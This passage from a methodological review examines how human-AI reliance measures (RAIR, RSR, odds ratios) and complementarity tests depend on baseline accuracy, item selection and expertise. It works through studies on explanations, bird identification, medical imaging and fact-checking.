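| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% | not significant |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% | not significant |
| Change in accuracy | −1.6 points | +2.5 points | +4.0 points (*p* = 0.02) |

The evidence for the rise in RAIR is borderline. In a statistical model that also included trust and confidence, the direct effect of explanations on RAIR fell just short of the usual significance threshold (*z* = 1.73). Schemmer and colleagues think that explanations worked partly by making people more confident after the advice. However, in their reported averages, confidence rose less with highlighting (0.06) than without it (0.19), so this part of their account is doubtful.

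The researchers picked reviews so that the AI was right on half of them, which gave each participant four or five at-risk cases on average. If the AI had been right on 86% of the reviews, its general accuracy, each participant would have had about one such case, and relative self-reliance would have been almost impossible to measure.

The accuracy figures are a poor guide to ordinary use because of how the items were sampled. Suppose people with a baseline accuracy of 55% switched at the same rates when the AI had its usual accuracy of 86%, and their errors were independent of the AI's. They would gain about 9 points from the AI's answer alone and 13 points with highlighting, because much more of the AI's advice would be correct. People might well treat a more accurate AI differently, but the calculation shows that accuracy gains depend strongly on the choice of items even when RAIR and RSR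 stay the same.

### Was the rise more than extra compliance?

Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighting did not simply make people follow the AI more often, because that would also have significantly reduced RSR. But RSR may have dropped even though the test found no significant drop. Participants followed wrong advice in 28.1% of at-risk cases without highlighting and 30.6% with it. The reported test result implies a standard error of about 4 percentage points for this difference, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 10. This interval includes a rise of 9 points, as large as the one for right advice.

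Highlighting increased switching by 9.3 points in correctable cases and 2.4 points in at-risk cases. A direct test would compare these increases, which differ by 6.9 points. If the two switching rates were unrelated across participants, the standard error of this difference would be about 6 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People who readily follow right advice probably also readily follow wrong advice, and this correlation would make the estimate more precise. But it would have to be about 0.7 for the difference to reach significance, which is unlikely when each person's rates come from about four cases.

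The accuracy figures support the claim better. Suppose an explanation makes people switch more often by the same amount, *d*, whether the AI is right or wrong. They gain on correctable cases and lose on at-risk cases. The share of items that are correctable minus the share that are at-risk always equals *a* − *h* in a yes/no task, so

*change in accuracy = d × (a − h)*

Here *a* is 50% and *h* is about 55%, so nine extra points of indiscriminate switching would have lowered accuracy by about half a point. People with highlighting improved by four points compared with the answer-only group. Some of that may be luck, since they happened to start 1.7 points lower and had more room to recover, and the two groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly. On balance, highlighting probably did more than increase compliance, but the evidence is weaker than Schemmer and colleagues suggest.

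RAIR and RSR may not capture all of the improvement. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the reported switching rates would produce a change of −1.2 points without highlighting and +0.7 with it. This 1.9-point gap is about half of the four-point difference. The rest could come from reviews where the person and the AI initially agreed, or from how the researchers averaged the rates.

The improvement also started from close to chance. In the answer-only group, participants kept 72% of their right answers when the AI was wrong (their RSR), which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But they also kept 70% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Their RAIR and RSR add up to 101.5%, about what people would get by switching at random on three disagreements in ten. With highlighting, the sum was 108.3%. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge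 that committing to a first answer may have made people reluctant to switch.

Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as one would expect if trust simply made them comply more. Both relationships were clearly significant. The 2022 workshop paper treats any intervention that raises RAIR and lowers RSR as having only increased over-reliance. This is too strict, since an explanation that raised RAIR by 30 points and lowered RSR by 2 would be a success. Whether such an intervention helps depends on the size of the two changes and how many cases each measure covers.

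### Pooling cases or averaging people

Researchers can calculate a group's RAIR from everyone's pooled correctable cases, or calculate each person's RAIR and average the results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) uses two imaginary participants to show why the choice matters.

Participants A and B each answer two questions, and the AI is right on both. Each participant initially gets the first question wrong and the second right. A ignores the AI's correction and B accepts it, so the pooled RAIR is 1/2, or 0.50. If B also gets the second question wrong at first and accepts the correction, the pooled RAIR rises to 2/3, or 0.67. Neither participant responds to correct advice differently than before, but B now accounts for two of the three cases. The average of their individual scores (0 for A and 1 for B) is 0.50 in both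 scenarios.

Casolin and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, participants with low baseline accuracy push the pooled RAIR up and the pooled RSR down, and that those with high baseline accuracy do the opposite. The first half of this rule holds in their example only because B, not A, accepts advice. If A had made the extra mistake and ignored the AI again, the pooled RAIR would have fallen to one in three. People with low baseline accuracy get more weight in a pooled RAIR because they have more correctable cases, and people with high baseline accuracy get more weight in a pooled RSR because they have more at-risk cases. Whether this weighting biases the pooled measure up or down depends on how each group responds to advice.

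If less accurate people are more willing to follow the AI, which seems plausible, pooling raises both measures. For example, this happens if one person has eight correctable and four at-risk cases and switches on three-quarters of each, while another has four correctable and eight at-risk cases and switches on a quarter of each.

| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate person | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
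| More accurate person | 1 of 4 (25%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Average of the two people | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled cases | 7 of 12 (58%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

Neither person can tell right advice from wrong, but the pooled figures suggest that they can, because the person who needs the advice more also follows it more. This makes the pair more accurate, but it doesn't show that either of them judged the AI's answers or explanations.

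Casolin and colleagues describe the original measures as pooled across participants. Schemmer and colleagues don't specify whether the trials summed in their formulas come from one participant or many. But their statistical tests need a score for each participant, so they probably averaged participants' scores instead of pooling the trials.

A hospital needs the pooled rate if it wants to know what share of its doctors' correctable errors the AI would fix, while a researcher who wants to know how a typical doctor treats advice needs the average. But averaging gives a person with one case as much influence as a person with eight, so a few nearly meaningless scores can move the result.

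### Few cases, or none

When a person has no cases to count, their score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Casolin and colleagues say this happens when a person's first answers match the AI's on every trial, but it can also happen when some answers differ. RSR is undefined for anyone who was never right at first on an item that the AI got wrong, even if they disagreed with the AI many times on other items.

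People with low baseline accuracy are the most likely to have no at-risk cases. If the AI is wrong on four items, someone who guesses on yes/no questions has a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong on all four. If the AI is wrong on only two, that person's chance of being wrong on both is 1 in 4, compared with 1 in 25 for someone who is right 80% of the time.

Casolin and colleagues give people with no at-risk cases a score of 50%, which they consider neutral because it implies that a person is equally likely to rely on themselves and on the AI. But 50% can be far from how people behave. Suppose that experts and novices would both keep 80% of their right answers, and that the AI is wrong on two items. Filling in 50% would then give experts an average RSR of about 79% and novices 72.5%, a gap of about six points between groups that behave identically. Filling in zero would make the gap larger.

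Leaving these people out avoids the made-up scores, but it mainly removes the least accurate participants. RAIR and RSR may also then describe somewhat different groups, so researchers who do this should report how many people each average includes.

Scores based on one or two cases are defined but very noisy. He and colleagues calculated RSR from sets of six logic questions, of which the AI got two wrong. A participant could have at most two at-risk cases, so their RSR for a set could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The standard deviations ranged from 43 to 48 points, close to the largest possible for a score between 0% and 100%.

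Noise on this scale can look like a psychological effect. He and colleagues sorted participants by whether they had overestimated or underestimated their score on the first set, and gave some of them a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. RSR fell from 72% on the first set to 30% on the second among those who had underestimated themselves, and rose from 29% to 52% among those who had overestimated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial gave the underestimators the illusion that they were better than the AI.

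A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. People who were lucky on the first set were more likely to have underestimated their score, and people who were unlucky were more likely to have overestimated it. Luck does not carry over to a second set, so both groups would have moved towards the middle even without a tutorial. He and colleagues compared participants with and without the tutorial and found no significant effect on reliance in the second set.

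### Comparing experts with novices

The number of cases behind each measure depends on baseline accuracy. If a person's errors are independent of the AI's, a study with *n* items should produce

*correctable cases = n × a × (1 − h)*

*at-risk cases = n × (1 − a) × h*

The table shows the expected numbers for twenty items.

| | Correctable | At-risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on 80%: expert (*h* = 80%) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
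| AI right on 80%: novice (*h* = 50%) | 8 | 2 |
| AI right on 50%: expert (*h* = 80%) | 2 | 8 |
| AI right on 50%: novice (*h* = 50%) | 5 | 5 |

With the more accurate AI, researchers can measure novices' RAIR much more precisely than experts'. Suppose an explanation raises RAIR from 65% to 75% in both groups, with 40 people in each condition. The novices would supply 320 correctable cases per condition and the experts 128. Even if all cases were independent, the increase would be significant for novices (*p* about 0.005) but not for experts (*p* about 0.08). Comparing only significance would wrongly suggest that the explanation helped only novices.

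Choosing items on which the AI is right half the time, as Schemmer and colleagues did, gives everyone more at-risk cases but leaves each expert with only two correctable ones. The only real remedy is to add items or people. The numbers in the table are also too high, because people and AI systems tend to find the same items hard. Chen and colleagues' tutors, for example, made far more unaided mistakes on the items the AI got wrong. If human and AI accuracy stay the same, each additional item that both get wrong removes one correctable case and one at-risk case.

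The other problem is that experts and novices make their mistakes on different items, and a larger sample does not solve it. Suppose the AI is right on sixteen items, twelve easy and four hard. Experts get three of the hard items wrong. Novices guess, and get six easy items and two hard ones wrong. Anyone who sees the AI's explanation, whether expert or novice, recognises their mistake 80% of the time on an easy item and 40% of the time on a hard one.

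| | Easy cases corrected | Hard cases corrected | RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | none to correct | 1.2 of 3 | 40% |
| Novices | 4.8 of 6 | 0.8 of 2 | 70% |

Experts and novices respond in the same way to every item, so the experts' 30-point lower RAIR does not reflect professional pride. RSR has a similar problem, because a novice who guessed right has no reasons to defend the answer, while an expert who answered correctly usually does. A difference in RSR might therefore reflect how firmly people held their first answers and have little to do with how well they judged the AI's explanation.

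Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing the groups only on items that people in both groups got wrong at first, or by using a statistical model that allows for differences between items. Both approaches need items that both experts and novices miss often enough, and there may be few.

Comparing the explanation and answer-only conditions within one group, either experts or novices, is safer. Everyone gives their first answer before seeing an explanation, so with random assignment the cases in the two conditions will be similar on average. But if explanations affect experts and novices differently, the difference may still be due to the items, since an explanation might work well on easy mistakes and badly on hard ones.

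### Technology dominance as odds ratios

The main alternative to RAIR and RSR comes from research on medical decisions. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, measure "technology dominance", the influence that an AI system exerts on human judgement. They divide it into a negative part, automation bias, and a positive part, algorithm appreciation. Their measures use the same four outcomes as RAIR and RSR but compare them as odds ratios, with *n* standing for all trials:

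*automation bias = [given up ÷ (n − given up)] ÷ [kept ÷ (n − kept)]*

*self-anchoring bias = [left wrong ÷ (n − left wrong)] ÷ [corrected ÷ (n − corrected)]*

"Given up" and "kept" are the numbers of at-risk cases in which the person abandoned or kept their right answer. "Left wrong" and "corrected" are the numbers of correctable cases in which the person's answer stayed wrong or became right. Campagner and colleagues call the second ratio "self-anchoring bias", and Casolin and colleagues call it "detrimental algorithmic aversion".

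In the ten trials at the start of this section, the person gave up one right answer and kept two, so automation bias is (1 ÷ 9) ÷ (2 ÷ 8), or 0.44. They left one correctable case wrong and corrected three, so self-anchoring bias is (1 ÷ 9) ÷ (3 ÷ 7), or 0.26. Lower is better for both. A ratio of 1 corresponds to an RSR or RAIR of 50%. (Campagner and colleagues write that automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 0, but in that case the ratio is infinite.)

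Campagner and colleagues calculated the ratios for four studies in which clinicians answered before seeing an AI's advice. When the relevant cases are a small share of all trials, each rate is roughly 1 ÷ (1 + ratio), which gives the approximate values in the table.

| Study | Automation bias | Approximate RSR | Self-anchoring bias | Approximate RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 0.21 | 83% | 1.90 | 34% |
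| Spinal X-rays | 0.19 | 84% | 0.20 | 83% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.30 | 77% | 0.96 | 51% |
| Knee MRI scans | 0.02 | 98% | 6.94 | 13% |

The twelve radiologists in the MRI study kept nearly all of their answers, right or wrong, and changed their minds to agree with the AI on only 3% of scans. Their automation bias of 0.02, which would look ideal on its own, therefore doesn't show that they could tell right advice from wrong. The orthopaedists in the X-ray study seem to have been much better at this, although there were only seven of them, with twelve images each.

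Campagner and colleagues prefer odds ratios to RAIR and RSR because they find them easier to interpret, which is a matter of taste, and because they expect them to be more precise, as the formulas use all *n* trials. But the additional trials add almost no precision to an estimate of how often people gave up a right answer to wrong advice, because in those trials either the person and the AI agreed, or the person was initially wrong and the AI was right.

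Including *n* also makes the ratio depend slightly on how many at-risk cases there are. A person who gives up a quarter of their right answers has an RSR of 75% whether two or eight of twenty trials are at-risk, but their automation bias is 0.32 with two and 0.26 with eight.

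## Whether person and AI together beat either alone

RAIR and RSR describe how people treat an AI's advice, but an organisation also has to decide whether to use the person, the AI or both. A novice who follows most of the AI's correct advice may improve a lot and still make more mistakes than the AI would alone. Many researchers therefore test for complementarity, which means the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone.

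### Three tests of one result

With *f* for final accuracy, complementarity requires

*f > the higher of h and a*

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) states the same condition in terms of errors. Schoeffer and colleagues use a weaker condition, that the final decisions are better than they would have been without a human, so *f* only has to exceed *a*. Other studies test only whether *f* exceeds *h*. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this "human augmentation" and calls complementarity "human-AI synergy".

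The same result can pass one test and fail another.

| *h* | *a* | *f* | Beats the person alone | Beats the AI alone | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 70% | Yes | No | No |
| 90% | 80% | 85% | No | Yes | No |
| 75% | 80% | 84% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the AI helped the person, but the AI alone would have done even better. In the second row, the AI's advice made a very good decision-maker five points worse. That result still passes the test that Schoeffer and colleagues use for concurrent studies, which may not measure *h*.

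In a yes/no task, a person with AI advice is more accurate than the AI alone only if they override its wrong advice more often than its right advice. Schoeffer and colleagues show that this requires following more than 2*a* − 1 of the advice, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person has to follow more than 80% of its advice. Someone who overrides 20 recommendations in 100 can correct at most ten mistakes, and the other overrides, at least ten, introduce as many errors or more. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 40%. People who saw explanation A in the earlier example followed only 30% of such an AI's advice, so they could not beat it even by catching all of its mistakes.

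### What novices and experts have to do to pass

For person and AI together to beat either alone, a novice who is less accurate than the AI has to score higher with its help than the AI does alone, while an expert who is more accurate than the AI has to beat their own unaided score. The table gives an example in which the AI is right on 80 of 100 items and people's errors are independent of the AI's.

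| Per 100 items | Novice (*h* = 60%) | Expert (*h* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score to beat | 80 (the AI's) | 90 (their own) |
| How to tie with that score | Copy the AI every time | Ignore the AI |
| Correctable cases | 32 | 8 |
| At-risk cases | 12 | 18 |
| Best possible score | 92 | 98 |

Suppose that people always end with either their own first answer or the AI's. The novice passes if the right answers they keep in at-risk cases outnumber the mistakes they leave uncorrected. If they keep their right answers in six of the 12 at-risk cases, they can leave at most five of their 32 mistakes uncorrected, so their RAIR has to be above 81%. The expert passes if the mistakes they correct outnumber the right answers they give up. If they correct four of their eight mistakes, they can give up their right answers in at most three of the 18 at-risk cases, so their RSR has to be above 78%. Passing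 therefore depends mostly on accepting right advice for the novice and on resisting wrong advice for the expert, and two groups that treat advice identically can get different results.

But experts are not always more accurate than the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which doctors had a median diagnostic-reasoning score of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Like novices, these doctors would have had to score far above their unaided level to beat the AI alone.

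*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows that a person and an AI together can beat the better of the two by at most the share of cases that only the person gets right or the share that only the AI gets right, whichever is smaller. This limit is 12 percentage points for the novice and eight for the expert. For someone exactly as accurate as the AI, at 80%, both shares would be 16%, so the limit would be 16 points. The limit is lower if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

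### How the choice of items decides who can pass

Researchers choose the items, and that choice determines *a*. Bansal, Wu and colleagues drew attention to this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which lists eight earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help people. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

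Bansal and colleagues therefore first measured how well people did unaided, and then picked items on which the AI was about as accurate. The AI was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews, which participants had to classify as positive or negative, and on 65% of the questions from a law-school admission test. The study recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and every group that had the AI's help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people got 82% right alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence.

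People who also saw an explanation got 88% right, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks. Complementarity in an explanation condition is therefore not evidence that the explanation helped, because people may achieve it just as well without one. Even when people and the AI were equally accurate on their own, combining them did not always produce a large gain. On the book reviews, where people and the AI tended to be wrong about the same items, seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised people's accuracy by only about 2% relative to working alone, compared with 20% on the law-school questions.

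A different selection can even change who scores higher. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers and an AI fact-checker judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate.

| | AI alone | People alone (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 on which the AI was least confident | 60.5% | 71.3% |

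The AI was more accurate than people on the full set, but people were more accurate on the 280 sentences, so a combination has to beat the more accurate of the two on each. Jain and colleagues therefore used people's verdicts on the 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest, which gave 89.3% accuracy. When people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Both combinations beat people alone and the AI alone, and neither required anyone to decide whether to follow the AI's answer.

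Other attempts to combine separate judgements have gained less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining their answers added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. To leave more room for improvement, Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a test model scored below 70%. Groups of three people then got 62.5% right by majority vote, and the language model Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0%. But their automatic rules for choosing between human and AI answers did slightly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

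A study with items selected like this can show that complementarity is possible, but not that people would achieve it in ordinary use, where the AI may be right much more often.

### The bird experiment

Casolin and colleagues also matched the AI's accuracy to their participants', then looked at whether people of different ability achieved complementarity. The 274 participants were 133 psychology students, 95 crowd workers and 46 people who volunteered in person at a university. Each participant named the bird species in the same 12 photographs, using reference pictures, then saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The AI was right on seven of the 12 (58%), close to people's average accuracy in pilot studies.

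The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw only the AI's suggestion. The second also saw highlighting on the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the suggestion, the third also saw two similar photographs from the AI's training data, and the fourth also saw the similar photographs with highlighting. The table gives averages across participants, including for RAIR and RSR.

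| Condition | First accuracy | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighting | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both combined | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

In every condition, final answers were significantly more accurate than both the first answers and the AI, so all four groups achieved complementarity. However, the improvement over first answers was less than one more correct answer per 12 photographs, and some of it may have come from looking at the photographs a second time.

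The explanations affected reliance more than accuracy. People who saw similar photographs, with or without highlighting, followed more of the AI's correct advice than people who saw highlighting alone (a higher RAIR), and more of its wrong advice than people who saw no explanation (a lower RSR). Because people and the AI were about equally accurate, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so a test of complementarity cannot detect this kind of change in reliance.

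### Splitting people at the AI's score

Casolin and colleagues then divided the participants in each condition into a "low-ability" group, who scored below the AI's 58.3%, and a "high-ability" group, who scored at or above it.

| | Final answers better than first answers | Final answers better than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | Yes, in all four conditions | No, in none |
| High ability | Only without an explanation | Yes, in all four conditions |

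Only high-ability people who saw no explanation met both requirements. Casolin and colleagues call this finding weak, because the improvement was significant only at the 90% level, with an interval from 0.2 to 10.0 points.

It is tempting to conclude that skilled people work well with an AI until explanations get in the way, but the way the researchers formed the groups produces much of the pattern. A group of people chosen for scoring at least as well as the AI starts out ahead of it. If they had all ignored its suggestions, they would still have beaten it on average. The low-ability group started behind and had to make up the whole gap first. (Casolin and colleagues describe the split as one of "baseline ability", which suggests that they used first answers. If they used final answers, the right-hand column would be true by definition.)

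For the high-ability group, only the comparison with their own first answers can show whether the AI helped. Improvement is harder to show in this group than in the low-ability group because they had fewer mistakes to correct and because, with only 12 items, some people score high or low by luck. The group did not improve significantly in the three explanation conditions, but this does not show that explanations did harm, because the differences between conditions in how much each ability group improved were not significant.

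The split shows a problem with testing everyone together. Suppose an AI is right 58% of the time, and half of the participants start out less accurate than the AI and half more accurate.

| | First accuracy | Final accuracy | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 45% | 57% | 58% |
| Stronger half | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| Everyone | 60% | 66% | 58% |

The two halves together achieve complementarity, but neither half does so separately. The weaker half improves with the AI's help but still does worse than the AI alone. The stronger half does better than the AI, but no better than it does without help. An organisation could do slightly better without collaboration by replacing the weaker half with the AI and letting the stronger half work alone, for an average of 66.5%. Casolin and colleagues' results look much like this example.

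A study that mixes experts and novices should therefore compare each group with its own benchmark, the higher of that group's *h* and the AI's *a*. Researchers should form the groups using something other than the test answers, such as training or a separate set of items, so that luck doesn't favor one group.

### The wider record

Complementarity, where a person and AI together beat either alone, is uncommon outside studies designed to make it likely. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) to compare different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

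On average, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. Both tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate on each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
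|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

These results suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The gain on the bird task does require some ability to tell when the AI is right, since people who switched to its answers at random would have scored between 73% and 81%. But a general reluctance to switch could explain part of the contrast, because keeping one's own answer lowers accuracy only a little when one is usually right, but a lot when the AI is usually right. The comparison is also between different tasks, so it does not establish that experts gain more than novices on the same task. That would require a study of both groups.

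The pattern has persisted with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. Without eight outlying experiments, the second figure falls to 0.20 but remains significant. That comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone, and it is unknown whether the combination achieved complementarity in those experiments.

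The two reviews differ on explanations. In the first, neither explanations nor the type of participant made a significant difference. In the second, working with the AI improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002), and crowd workers improved less than other participants. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI systems or more suitable tasks. The link with explanations also applies only to the easiest of the three tests, whether person and AI together beat the person alone. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI, as Jain and colleagues did, also did better on complementarity (*p* = 0.031).

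### When complementarity is the wrong goal

Where the law or professional ethics requires a person to make the decision, the AI cannot be used alone. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every diagnosis needs to know whether the doctor does better with the AI than without it, so *f* > *h* is an improvement even if *f* is below *a*.

Ferrario and colleagues object that complementarity is only a relative standard. A person who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 35% of the time meet it if they reach 40% together, which would be useless for most purposes. The standard also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time and effort it requires, so an improvement of half a point counts as a success even if every decision takes twice as long. And decisions about a particular group of patients or applicants can get worse even when there is an overall gain.

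Complementarity can be misleading when a person's job is to catch rare but serious AI errors. Suppose an AI is right on 990 of 1,000 scans, and two doctors check its answers. Each doctor alone is less accurate than the AI.

| | AI errors caught (of 10) | Right answers overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 8 | 20 | 97.8% |
| Doctor B | 1 | 0 | 99.1% |

Only doctor B achieves complementarity. But most patients would choose doctor A if the AI's ten errors were missed tumours and a needless override only meant a second scan. A hospital should measure how many of the AI's errors its doctors catch and how often they override it needlessly, and weigh the two by their consequences.

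Overall accuracy can also rise while people become worse at catching errors. Shi and colleagues had 416 people do tasks involved in overseeing AI systems, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Some worked unaided. Others chose among up to three answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale, or reviewed Gemini's answers to parts of the task. With Gemini's help, the majority vote of three people was right 64.5% of the time, up from 62.5% without help. But on the items that Gemini got wrong when working alone, the vote's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Sonnet's help barely changed overall accuracy, and accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

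Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish cause and effect, and the answers people saw were not always the ones the models gave on their own. Still, the drops are large, and they also appeared in a task where errors could be dangerous. People judged detailed unsafe plans correctly 89.7% of the time when unaided, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

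## How a gap in baseline accuracy creates or hides an expertise effect

Experts and novices usually differ in baseline accuracy (*h*), so the same AI advice gives them different numbers of mistakes to correct and right answers to lose. Two groups can therefore respond to the advice identically but gain very different amounts of accuracy, or respond very differently and gain the same amount. In the simplest case, the gain depends only on *h*, the AI's accuracy (*a*), the share of correctable mistakes that people fix by following the AI (RAIR), and the share of right answers they keep when the AI contradicts them (RSR).

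### From behaviour to gain

Suppose a person answers a yes/no question, sees the AI's answer and answers again. Suppose also that their errors are independent of the AI's, and that they never change an answer the AI agrees with. Every item is then one of four kinds: the person's first answer and the AI's answer are both right, both are wrong, only the person's is right, or only the AI's is right.

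| First answer and AI's answer | Share of items | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | *h* × *a* | None |
| Person wrong, AI right (correctable) | *a*(1 − *h*) | + RAIR |
| Person right, AI wrong (at-risk) | *h*(1 − *a*) | − (1 − RSR) |
| Both wrong | (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*) | None |

Multiplying each share by its change and adding the results gives

*gain = a(1 − h) × RAIR − h(1 − a) × (1 − RSR)*

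The term before the minus sign is the share of items on which the person starts out wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches to the AI's answer. The term after it is the share on which the person starts out right, the AI is wrong, and the person still switches.

The formula also works with more than two options if people always end with either their own first answer or the AI's, because switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't change accuracy.

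A higher baseline reduces the gain because it leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. If two groups have the same RAIR and RSR and sometimes switch answers, the less accurate group gains more, however accurate the AI is.

### The same behaviour, different gains

Suppose the AI is right on 80% of items, novices on 50% and experts on 80%. Both groups correct 60% of their mistakes when the AI is right, and keep 70% of their right answers when the AI is wrong.

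| Per 100 items | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctable cases | 40 | 16 |
| Mistakes corrected | 24 | 9.6 |
| At-risk cases | 10 | 16 |
| Right answers given up | 3 | 4.8 |
| Gain in points | 21 | 4.8 |
| Final accuracy | 71% | 84.8% |

The two groups responded to the advice in the same way, but a researcher could draw different conclusions about expertise depending on the measure. The AI helped novices more than four times as much as experts, so a researcher who compares gains might conclude that novices benefit most from AI. Testing for complementarity might instead lead to the conclusion that it takes expertise to work well with AI, because only the experts, at 84.8%, beat the AI's 80%, while novices reached 71%.

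The gap between the groups also shrinks, from 30 points to 13.8. When groups behave alike, the gap always shrinks by the fraction

*a × RAIR + (1 − a) × (1 − RSR)*

which is 54% here. A finding that AI narrows the gap between experts and novices is therefore no evidence that novices use it better. With the same behaviour, anyone with a baseline above about 89% would become less accurate, because they would give up more right answers than they corrected mistakes.

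The novices' larger gain still matters a great deal to the people who depend on their decisions, because it means 21 more correct decisions in every hundred. But the size of the gain comes from the novices' lower starting accuracy and doesn't measure how well they judged the advice.

People in published studies tend to switch less than this. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets covering over 41,000 decisions on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. At those rates, the novices in the example would gain 11.6 points and the experts 2.2, so both gains would be smaller but even more lopsided.

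### An explanation that only persuades

An explanation that makes everyone ten percentage points more likely to switch, whether the AI is right or wrong, would raise RAIR from 60% to 70% and lower RSR from 70% to 60% in both groups.

Per 100 items, novices correct four more mistakes and give up one more right answer, so their accuracy rises by three points. Experts correct 1.6 more mistakes and give up 1.6 more right answers, so theirs doesn't change. The explanation taught neither group anything and only made both more compliant, but a study would find that it helped novices and did nothing for experts. Researchers might mistakenly suggest that novices had learned something from the reasoning that experts already knew.

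Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when people cannot tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they follow. Each extra percentage point of advice followed adds 2*a* − 1 points of accuracy, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, so an AI that is right 80% of the time adds 0.6 points. The novices fit this rule, gaining three points when they follow five more pieces of advice per 100 items, but the experts follow 3.2 more and gain nothing.

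The experts depart from the rule because they follow extra advice only in cases where they had disagreed with the AI, and the AI is right in only half of those (16 of 32). The novices in this example are guessing, so the AI is as accurate when they disagree with it (40 of 50) as it is overall. Whether persuasion improves a person's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree, and the AI is right less often in those cases as the person's own accuracy rises. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right on 77% of all cases but on only about 62% of those where a person had disagreed with it.

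Berger and colleagues also provide something close to a real example of this effect. They compared AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, the tie-breaker, settles any disagreement without seeing the AI's answer. Tie-breakers agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong. These rates add up to 118%, compared with 114% for people who received advice, so the tie-breakers were not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although they sided with the AI far more often.

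This procedure beat AI advice by about 4.5 points overall. In the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without AI, it beat advice by 8 points for the least accurate third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate third. More agreement with the AI should produce this order, but another reason for it is that the least accurate people were paired with tie-breakers who were, on average, better than they were.

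### Equal gains from unequal behaviour

A gap in baseline accuracy can also hide a real difference. Suppose the accuracies are the same as before, but novices have a RAIR of 35% and an RSR of 60%, while experts have a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 82.5%.

| Per 100 items | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected | 14 of 40 | 12.8 of 16 |
| Right answers given up | 4 of 10 | 2.8 of 16 |
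| Gain in points | 10 | 10 |
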